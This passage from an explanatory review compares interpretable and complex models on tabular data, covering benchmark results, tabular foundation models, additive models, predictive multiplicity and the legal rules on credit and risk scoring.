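### Seven data sets side by side

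*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports macro F1 scores for three standard methods on seven public data sets, and these scores show that noise and complexity are only loosely connected. The F1 score for a class combines the share of predictions of that class that are correct with the share of cases in that class that are correctly predicted. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over all classes, and a perfect score is 1.

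| Prediction | Records | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Customers leaving | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Income | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Spam email | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Gesture phase | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Forest type | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Car rating | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |

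Several rows fit Rudin's division. XGBoost predicts nearly all forest types and car ratings correctly, so those data can't contain much noise, and it far outperforms logistic regression on them. It does much worse on credit risk, where it leads logistic regression by only 1.5 points.

The data on customers leaving fit this pattern less well. XGBoost's F1 score of 0.750 suggests a good deal of noise, but logistic regression still scores 15 points lower. A single decision tree closes most of that gap, so the difference was mainly due to the choice of simple model. Part of it may also come from using F1, which is low for a model that rarely predicts the less common class, even if the model ranks customers well.

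On gesture phases, XGBoost beats the tree by 19 points but scores only 0.638. That low score could reflect noise or a pattern that XGBoost has not fully learned. Rudin's division is therefore harder to apply to an unfamiliar table of data than to photographs of chairs.

### Boosted trees lose the top places

Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks, have overtaken boosted trees at the top of the benchmarks, according to *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, tree-based models still outperformed deep learning on typical tabular data (Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2022), which agreed with Rudin's low opinion of neural networks for such data.

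TabICLv2 is a neural network with about 28 million weights. Its developers tested it on two general collections of data sets, TabArena (51 data sets) and TALENT (300). Without tuning, it did substantially better than heavily tuned versions of CatBoost and XGBoost. Newer models have since overtaken it. *TabAbax* (2026) reports a TabArena ranking of 99 methods in which a foundation model called Kumo-Tabular is first, with a win rate of 95% against the others.

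TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point lead means a method should win on about ten data sets for each one it loses. In *TabArena* (2025), tuned CatBoost was rated 1,489 and tuned linear models 919. That 570-point gap implies CatBoost would do better on about 96% of data sets.

Elo counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, so the benchmark also reports "improvability", the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's. It averaged 7.6% for CatBoost and 30.6% for the linear models. On a data set where the best AUC was 0.80, those percentages would correspond to AUCs of about 0.78 and 0.71.

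Neither measure shows how much complexity helps when outcomes are noisy. If the best method has an AUC of 0.999 and a simple one has 0.990, the simple method's improvability is 90%. If the AUCs are 0.750 and 0.741, the gap is the same but the improvability is only 3.5%. Data sets with little noise can therefore dominate the average. The linear models are also a weak baseline.

The lead of foundation models over boosted trees also varies with the data. In a second comparison in *TabAbax*, TabICLv2 and tuned CatBoost were seven Elo points apart, well within the margin of error. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost on medical data. TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher on diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885), but these gaps were smaller than the variation between repeats. It scored clearly lower on two intensive-care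 databases, MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792).

### What additive models leave behind

A fairer test of Rudin's claim compares complex models with additive ones. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) made this comparison in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, while studying a different question. They used eight data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, including diabetes, heart disease, spam and wine quality. On each, they tuned four kinds of black-box model (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines) and also fitted an additive model with smooth curves and a plain linear model. The average AUCs over 20 random splits were 0.917 for the black boxes, 0.900 for the additive model and 0.883 for the linear one.

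Allowing curves closed half the gap between the linear model and the black boxes, and the additive model achieved 96% of the black boxes' improvement over chance. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining 1.7 points to interactions, which is plausible, but poorly chosen smoothing in the additive model would also leave a gap. The black-box figure averages four methods, so the best method on each data set would have a larger lead. Because the AUCs are averages over very different problems, they do not show whether the gap was smaller where outcomes were noisier.

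A model's predictions can be divided into an overall average, one curve for each feature, and the interactions that remain. If the features are independent, these parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up. Selbæk and Hammer prove that in that case the best additive approximation keeps all the curves and loses exactly the variance of the interactions.

Suppose that 30% of borrowers default, that the variance of their true risks is 0.04, and that interactions account for a quarter of that variance. Predicting 30% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.21, predicting the true risks gives 0.17, and the best additive model gives 0.18. Even with unlimited data, an additive model can therefore achieve only 75% of the possible improvement. Uniform label noise would not change that share, which depends only on the interactions.

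The broader comparisons suggest that interactions between variables are often weak in tabular data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared a new generation of additive models with black-box models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, call the results strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but note that the study left out other kinds of interpretable model.

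Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. For numerical outcomes, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were consistently best. For yes-or-no outcomes, they found no stable ranking among the methods, which included logistic regression, additive models and sparse trees. They also could not predict the best method from the number of records, the number of features or how linear the data were. A researcher who tries only one kind of simple model may therefore miss a better one and wrongly attribute a complex model's advantage to its complexity. The study included no black-box models, so it did not measure the difference in performance between them and interpretable models.

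### Sample size

Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that tested additive models and neural networks on the same data sets, 430 in all. The papers' own conclusions favored neural networks on 27% of the data sets and additive models on 19%. The result was a tie on 9% and unclear on most of the rest.

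The reviewers then analyzed the reported results directly. Their AUC analysis covered 111 data sets from 37 papers. In studies before 2017, additive models did better on data sets with up to 350 records. Neural networks did slightly better on data sets with at least 2,800 records in studies until about 2015. In later studies, sample size made no detectable difference.

This is weaker evidence for additive models than it appears, because most of the neural networks were tiny. Where papers reported the size, the median network had 21 weights, not counting the input layer. The median data set had only seven predictors, which leaves few interactions to find. The results also seem to have depended more on who did the study than on the data. After the reviewers adjusted for sample size and the other recorded characteristics, 97% of the remaining variation in the AUC comparison was between papers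 rather than within them. Differences in tuning and data preparation, which most papers did not describe, could easily explain that variation.

Foundation models, which began as a tool for small tables, have changed how much sample size matters. Baesens and colleagues list a limit of about 1,000 rows for the first TabPFN (2023), 10,000 for its 2025 successor and a million for TabICLv2. On the TALENT benchmark, TabICLv2 ranked near the top across data sets from 1,000 to 100,000 records.

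TabICLv2 also did well with very little data. Qu and colleagues cut 101 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes down to 16 records each and ranked nine methods by AUC, without tuning any of them on the data. Average ranks (lower is better) included 4.00 for RealTabPFN-2.5, another foundation model, 4.11 for TabICLv2, 4.91 for random forests, 6.57 for XGBoost and 6.76 for CatBoost. TabICLv2 has 28 million weights, so its rank suggests that noise and small samples do not always put large models at a disadvantage. The nine methods did not include a linear or additive model, though, and with 16 records a rule as crude as Burgess's might have been competitive.

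### Why pretraining weakens the argument from noise

Rudin and colleagues describe a path from noise to simplicity in which the analyst responds to overfitting by choosing from a simpler class of models. Prior knowledge about which patterns are likely can also help prevent overfitting.

Suppose that six of ten similar borrowers defaulted. An estimate based only on those ten would put the risk at 60%. A lender who has seen many such groups, usually with default rates near 30%, would estimate a lower risk. If that experience counts for as much as 20 earlier borrowers with six defaults, the estimate becomes (6 + 6)/(10 + 20), or 40%. This adjustment gives the ten noisy outcomes less weight without making the model simpler.

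Pretraining gives a network something like this experience. Qu and colleagues generated about 35 million artificial tables. For each one, they drew a random network of causes and effects, used some of its quantities as the features and outcome, and left others out. The hidden quantities make the outcome partly unpredictable from the features, just as a missing housing record makes a parolee's outcome partly unpredictable. They also discarded tables on which a simple tree-based model predicted no better than a constant, which removed about 35% of the classification tables in the first stage of training.

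The network's weights were then adjusted to minimize the average over these tables of

−log *q*(*y* | *x*, *D*)

where *D* is the set of example rows, *x* is a new row and *q* is the probability that the network gives to its actual outcome *y*. This loss is severe for confident mistakes. Using natural logarithms, a prediction that gives the actual outcome a probability of 1% costs 4.6, while one that gives it 30% costs 1.2. A network that reached extreme conclusions from a few contradictory examples would have had a high loss in pretraining.

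The network's 28 million weights are all fixed before a lender uses it. The lender's data is not used to estimate them, so the formula by which extra parameters raise the error in a small sample does not apply to them.

Qu and colleagues tested how well this works when labels are unreliable. They chose the six TabArena data sets with yes-or-no outcomes on which the best method had the highest AUC, so that the original labels contained little noise. They then replaced between 0% and 50% of the training labels with random ones. If the random labels were evenly split, half would match the originals by chance, so replacing 50% of labels would amount to flipping 25%. They ran the test on five random splits of the data, each time holding back 40% for testing. CatBoost used well-chosen default settings. Its predictions combined models from eight-fold cross-validation, each of which stopped adding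 trees when its AUC on the held-out part no longer improved. As the share of random labels rose, TabICLv2 and RealTabPFN-2.5 tended to lose less performance than the tree-based methods.

The pretrained networks did better relative to the trees as the training labels got worse, which is evidence against the idea that noise necessarily favors the smaller or simpler model. It is weaker evidence about parole or lending, because only the training labels became noisier. The test therefore measured how well each method recovers a clear pattern from bad examples. If the outcomes in the test data had been just as noisy, the differences between methods would have shrunk. The random labels were also spread evenly over all cases, and the data sets, chosen for their high AUCs, are unlike those on recidivism. The networks were compared only with tree-based methods. A sparse additive model, which cannot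 express most chance patterns, might have lost even less accuracy.

Constraining a model therefore helps when outcomes are noisy, and using a small model is one way to do that. An additive model is constrained by the assumption that effects add up, which helps if they roughly do. A pretrained network relies on the assumption that the new table resembles the artificial ones it was trained on. Either assumption can be wrong, and a poor match with the artificial tables is one possible reason for TabPFN-3's weak results on intensive-care data.

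Linear formulas can retain some of a pretrained foundation model's advantage over boosted trees. The method by Eisenberg and colleagues, which uses the foundation model TabICLv2 to fit a separate linear formula for each person, was more accurate than the boosted-tree model CatBoost in 266 of 386 tests.

### Pictures and heart traces

Simple models work on tables partly because someone has already chosen the columns. "Number of earlier arrests" means the same thing in every row, and a higher number usually means more risk. A raw signal has no such columns. A ten-second heart trace recorded 500 times a second from 12 leads contains 60,000 numbers, and the 2,000th number on one lead means nothing alone. If the recording had started a fifth of a second later, nearly every number would change, though the patient's heart would be the same, so a point score based on individual numbers would be useless.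 A model with many layers of calculation, or a cardiologist, must first find the beats and their shapes wherever they occur. Once either has measured the heart rate and the length of each interval, those measurements form a table, and a small model may be enough.

How complex a model must be to read its inputs is separate from how noisy the outcome is. Recognizing a tumor that is already visible is close to Rudin's chair example. Predicting which women will develop breast cancer years later is noisy, because two women with very similar mammograms can have different outcomes. Yet Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that a widely used black-box model predicts this risk well from mammograms. The complex model was useful despite the noise because the images contained information that no one had yet recorded as a variable.

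Rudin's team then found that the model relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, which nobody had recognized as a predictor of future cancer. They replaced some of the model's opaque parts with an explicit comparison of the two sides. The new model was much simpler and predicted nearly as well. This supports Rudin's view that a noisy outcome often depends on something simple. But the team found the asymmetry by examining a complex model that already worked, and the simpler version must still process an image, so neither model is simple enough to fit on an index card.

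### Which explanation has the best evidence?

The type of data is the best-supported explanation for when complex models predict better. Complex networks clearly outperform simple models on images and language, and Rudin accepts this. It remains uncertain how much they add when predicting a distant and noisy outcome from a raw signal, though the mammogram model is one case in their favor.

Sample size comes second, because researchers have varied it while holding everything else constant. In the credit benchmark, CatBoost's lead over logistic regression shrank to almost nothing with 750 loans, but TabPFN-3 still predicted better than logistic regression. A small sample alone is therefore no longer enough reason to expect simple and complex models to predict equally well.

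An additive model must fall short by the variance of the interactions, but for most real datasets researchers have only inferred that variance from the difference in performance between two fitted models. The difference was under one AUC point for convictions in Kentucky and 1.7 points in Selbæk and Hammer's data.

Of the explanations for why simple and complex models tie, noise has the most developed theory but the weakest evidence. Noise surely shrinks the differences between models in percentage points. But Boner and colleagues added noise and refitted only sparse trees, while Qu and colleagues added noise and compared pretrained networks with tree-based methods. Neither experiment tested whether a complex model's lead over a well-built additive model narrows as outcomes become noisier, as Rudin's explanation predicts.

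## What does near-equal accuracy mean for the choice of a model?

Models with similar average scores can differ in ways that matter to the agency using them. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 parolees will be arrested again. Model A identifies 100 people at very high risk but cannot distinguish levels of risk among the rest. Model B splits everyone into a riskier half and a safer half.

| Model | Group | People | Arrested again | Rate |
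|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Highest risk | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| A | Everyone else | 900 | 220 | 24% |
| B | Riskier half | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| B | Safer half | 500 | 100 | 20% |

Both models have an AUC of 0.62, and both predict the correct risk for each group. However, an outreach team with 100 places would reach 80 people who would otherwise be arrested again if it used Model A, but only about 40 if it used Model B. A parole board ending supervision for 500 people would do better with Model B, because about 100 of them would be arrested again, compared with about 122 if the board chose them from Model A's larger group.

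The AUC also ignores calibration, so the tabular foundation model in the credit benchmark could rank borrowers best and still predict too few defaults. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that how much "equally good" models disagreed varied considerably depending on whether the researchers defined that group by training loss, AUC or calibration error.

Models with similar overall AUCs can also have different AUCs within a subgroup. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) takes all the models whose overall AUC is within a margin of the best and finds the largest difference in AUC between any two of them among patients in the subgroup. The result depends on the margin, which was 0.02 in that study. A logistic regression was 0.049 below the best model, so its disagreements with a random forest did not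 count. Chance also inflates the largest difference among many models, so a small subgroup may look more vulnerable than it is.

### Different predictions for the same person

Predictive multiplicity is disagreement among equally accurate models about the same person. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure it by comparing the most accurate model in a class with all the others whose error rates are within a chosen margin of its own. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one of those other models reverses the best model's prediction. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if an agency replaced the best model with one of the others.

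In their example, the outcome happens only to people with exactly one of two features, and 100 people are divided evenly among the four combinations. Four linear classifiers tie for best, each wrong about a different group of 25. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. Everyone is misclassified by one of the four and correctly classified by the other three, so the ambiguity is 100%. The outcomes contain no noise, so the disagreement comes entirely from the limits of linear models. A decision tree with four leaves would classify everyone correctly.

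Marx and colleagues then studied linear classifiers on eight recidivism data sets. To calculate ambiguity, they fitted, for each person, the most accurate classifier that reversed that person's prediction, and checked whether its error was within the margin. With a margin of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. On COMPAS data it was 44%, and the discrepancy was 17%. The COMPAS models were linear and had only 18 features, so choosing a simple kind of model does not remove the problem.

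These are worst cases, because the method is designed to find conflicting models. When the researchers instead fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties, they found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured the disagreement that comes from ordinary training. They drew 101 random resamples of the training data, fitted a model to each, and calculated every test person's self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree. If *B*₀ models predict "no" and *B*₁ predict "yes", and *B* is the total,

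self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁/[*B*(*B* − 1)]

If 91 models trained on different resamples predict one outcome for a person and 10 predict the other, the person's self-consistency is 0.82. An even split gives about 0.5. For random forests on COMPAS data, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so their predictions depended on which resample the analyst used.

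Cooper and colleagues suggest letting the models vote and making no prediction when self-consistency is below a threshold, such as 0.75. On a set of census records, individual forests were wrong for 17% of people. Voting was wrong for 8% of the people it made a prediction for, and would have been wrong for close to 40% of the rest. The method identifies many of the hard cases, but with forests on COMPAS data it would leave almost half the people without a prediction. A vote of 101 forests is also harder to read than one forest. Scorecards avoid this problem because averaging the points from 101 of them gives another scorecard.

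Evidence is mixed on whether multiplicity affects some groups more than others. Marx and colleagues found that ambiguity in predicting violent rearrest was 73% for African Americans and 37% for white defendants. In the 2022 study of risk scores, ambiguity in predicting rearrest was 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. Yet Cooper and colleagues found almost no racial difference in self-consistency on COMPAS data. Worst-case measures and ordinary resampling can evidently give different results, so a court should know which one an auditor used.

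Models that predict well can still give the same patient very different risks. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) fitted 59,400 models for diagnosing ovarian cancer and applied them all to the same 100 patients. The models covered every combination of 33 ways of building the model, six ways of handling the measurements and three hospitals as the source of the data, each repeated on 100 random samples. The average AUC was 0.92 to 0.93. When only the random sample changed, the middle 95% of a patient's estimated risks spanned 22 percentage points with 400 training records and four with 10,000. When the building method, the handling of measurements and the hospital changed too, the span was still 39 points with 10,000 records.

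More data therefore removed most of the disagreement due to sampling but little of the rest. The larger samples were synthetic, and part of the 39 points reflects real differences between hospitals. A model can improve decisions on average even if it is unreliable for an individual patient. Barreñada and colleagues therefore do not conclude that doctors should stop using such models, but they think doctors should tell patients about the uncertainty.

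### Why noise allows disagreement but does not force it

When two yes-or-no models disagree about a person, one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. On COMPAS data, the best linear model was wrong for 32.7% of people. A model with an error rate within one percentage point of that could disagree with it about at most 66.4% of people, but the actual maximum was 17%.

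Noise raises this limit, but how much models disagree depends on how many people are close to the cut-off. If everyone has a true risk of 50%, any predictions will be right about half the time, so two equally accurate models could disagree about everyone. If everyone has a true risk of 30%, outcomes are still very noisy, but good models almost always agree. The best model predicts "no" for everyone, and each change to "yes" adds 0.4 errors on average, so a model within one percentage point of the best model's accuracy can differ from it on at most 2.5% of people.

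*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a result that independently trained models disagree about as often as they are wrong. This does not hold for every noisy task, since in Catalonia pairs of point scores disagreed on only 9% of people, although each score was wrong for about 35%. The same paper reports that larger models disagreed less on medical tasks because they were more accurate, so choosing a simpler model does not always make predictions less arbitrary.

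Predicted risks leave less room for disagreement than yes-or-no guesses. For two models *f* and *g*, the average squared difference between their predicted risks is

2(Brier score of *f* + Brier score of *g*) − 4(Brier score of their average)

Suppose both models score 0.18 and the noise floor is 0.17. Averaging their predictions lowers the score by a quarter of the mean squared difference between them. The averaged predictions cannot score below the floor, so the mean squared difference is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical difference of 20 percentage points. If both models reached the floor, they would have to agree on each person's risk. Large differences in predicted risk are therefore a sign that at least one model is some way from the best possible predictions.

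*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) studies when models trained on separate samples approximately agree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) tests three ways to reduce disagreement. The first corrects training labels that no good model can predict. The second uses separate validation data to fix models that are biased for people similar to the person being assessed, and the third reconciles pairs of models that disagree about those similar people. In the tests, these methods reduced disagreement while accuracy remained competitive.

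### Choosing among the good models

Having many good models also gives an agency a choice. Rudin and colleagues propose listing the whole Rashomon set and letting people who know the field pick from it. One interactive display shows 1,365 sparse trees for the COMPAS data. If a lender wants a model in which more debt never lowers the predicted risk, a program can search the list for models that meet this condition. It can also search for models that meet a fairness rule, such as similar error rates across racial groups. A complete list can also show whether a fairer model of that type exists at the same accuracy.

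A second criterion may still not narrow the choice to a single model. When Marx and colleagues selected COMPAS models for the smallest racial gap in accuracy, 102 were within 1% of the best on that criterion too. An agency that searches over a thousand models for the smallest gap should check the selected model on new people, because its gap in the original data will be small partly by chance. A lender could also choose, from models of near-equal accuracy, whichever gives the most convenient explanation of its decisions.

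Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, examine security and privacy. Suppose borrowers learn that a lender's tree has a cut-off at 50% of available credit, and they move debts around to stay just below it. The lender could switch to an equally accurate tree that relies on other features. The switch helps only if the new tree classifies some of the altered records differently, and it can lower the error rate on those records by at most the share it classifies differently. In the experiments, trees that differed more from the attacked tree were generally more accurate on the altered records.

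Publishing many models can, however, expose the data used to train them. Hsu and colleagues fitted sets of trees to 100 records and gave as many as 200 trees to a program that tries to reconstruct the training data. It reconstructed the data more accurately when the trees were more varied. A single small tree reveals little, because it has few questions and leaves. A real lender would have far more than 100 records, so the experiment is better evidence that variety reduces privacy than of how much danger actual borrowers face. Switching models also means that two identical applicants may get different decisions in different months.

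The set of models with near-equal accuracy changes little when only a few records change. If *K* of *n* records change, each model's error rate moves by at most *K*/*n*, so the gap between two models moves by at most 2*K*/*n*. With 10,000 records and 100 changes, every model that was within two percentage points of the best is still within four points of the best on the new data. An agency can thus update its data without repeating the search for models.

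### Should interpretable models be the default?

In 2019, Rudin considered a rule that would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Rudin and colleagues now recommend interpretable models by default where outcomes are noisy and such models have done well in studies of similar problems, as in recidivism. They allow exceptions when a black box is 100% accurate, when nobody needs a reason for its predictions, or when building an interpretable model is impractical. Semenova and colleagues argue that noise provides a technical justification for using interpretable models, in addition to the usual arguments from fairness and transparency.

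A company cannot prove that no interpretable model would match its black box. RiskSLIM can certify the best score on the training data, and GOSDT the best tree, but each covers only one class of models. Rudin's 2019 article also proposed a weaker rule, that a company introducing a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. A regulator could enforce this more easily, though it would need to check that the company had fitted the interpretable models well.

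Defenders of complex models answer that small gains matter at scale, since one AUC point could save a large lender over a million dollars. Borrowers can also benefit. In FinRegLab's data, XGBoost narrowed the racial gap in accuracy. Advocates of simple models can reply that a well-built additive model might keep much of the gain. They also point to typing errors in COMPAS inputs, which Rudin notes have affected decisions. A clerk has fewer chances to make such an error when entering three facts than when entering a hundred.

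Another defense of complex models is that people can audit them and explain their predictions afterwards. An auditor can compare error rates between groups without understanding the formula. For individual predictions, LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behavior around one case, and SHAP divides the prediction into a contribution from each feature. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) reports criticism that such methods only approximate the model and that people can manipulate them. It also notes that there is no standard way to compare their quality.

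Selbæk and Hammer tested explanations by trying to rebuild a model's predictions from them. They also damaged explanations to test whether common quality measures would detect it. Two measures that reward short, concentrated explanations gave the damaged versions better scores, and another did not detect when they shuffled an explanation. This weakens the case for relying on explanations that nobody has tested against the model. But the rebuilding test is one way to check them, and SHAP did best on it with real data. Rudin and colleagues object that a rejected applicant cannot run such a check, whereas anyone can add up the points on a scorecard.

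Simple models do not always help the people who use them. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important feature in two public-policy settings. Black-box models could be as understandable as interpretable ones, and extra information about a model sometimes confused people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a linear model. Those who saw a two-feature model's weights could predict its output better, but they were no better at deciding when to follow it. Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

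These studies are good evidence against assuming that a judge or loan officer will use a readable model wisely. They are weaker evidence about specialists who have time to inspect the model. The doctors who found the asthma term in the pneumonia model were looking for errors before anyone used it on patients. A readable model makes that kind of inspection possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it.

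### What the law requires

US law does not prescribe a type of model for credit decisions, but Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific principal reasons or say how to request them. Stating that the applicant's score was too low is not enough, and the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. The official commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for other applicants. If someone gets 10 points for payment history against an average of 40, and 25 for length of credit against an average of 30, payment history is the principal reason.

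A lender can read the reasons for a denial directly from a scorecard. In boosted trees, a feature's effect depends on the other features, so the lender needs a method such as SHAP to divide the prediction among them, and different methods can produce different reasons. Two equally accurate models could also give different reasons for the same denial, even if both were scorecards.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that a judge may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing even though its formula is secret. The score must not determine the sentence, and the report containing it must warn the judge about the tool's limitations.

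The European Union's AI Act sets duties according to risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use, and individual crime prediction as a practice prohibited since February 2025. The Act's actual ban is narrower, covering predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Act treats other tools that police and similar authorities use to predict reoffending as high-risk.

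Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave the changes final approval at the end of June. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

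When the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, each system will need an "appropriate level of accuracy", and its provider will have to give users information about its performance. The Act does not require an interpretable model or proof that no interpretable model would perform as well. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Act requires information about accuracy for specific individuals as well as for whole data sets. No court has tested this reading, and the relevant article refers to "specific persons or groups of persons", which an authority might read as requiring only results for each group.

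Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that providers search for other models of similar accuracy and tell users which people receive conflicting predictions, so that a human can review those cases. A provider could identify these people with any kind of model by retraining it under different settings and counting how often each person's prediction changes.
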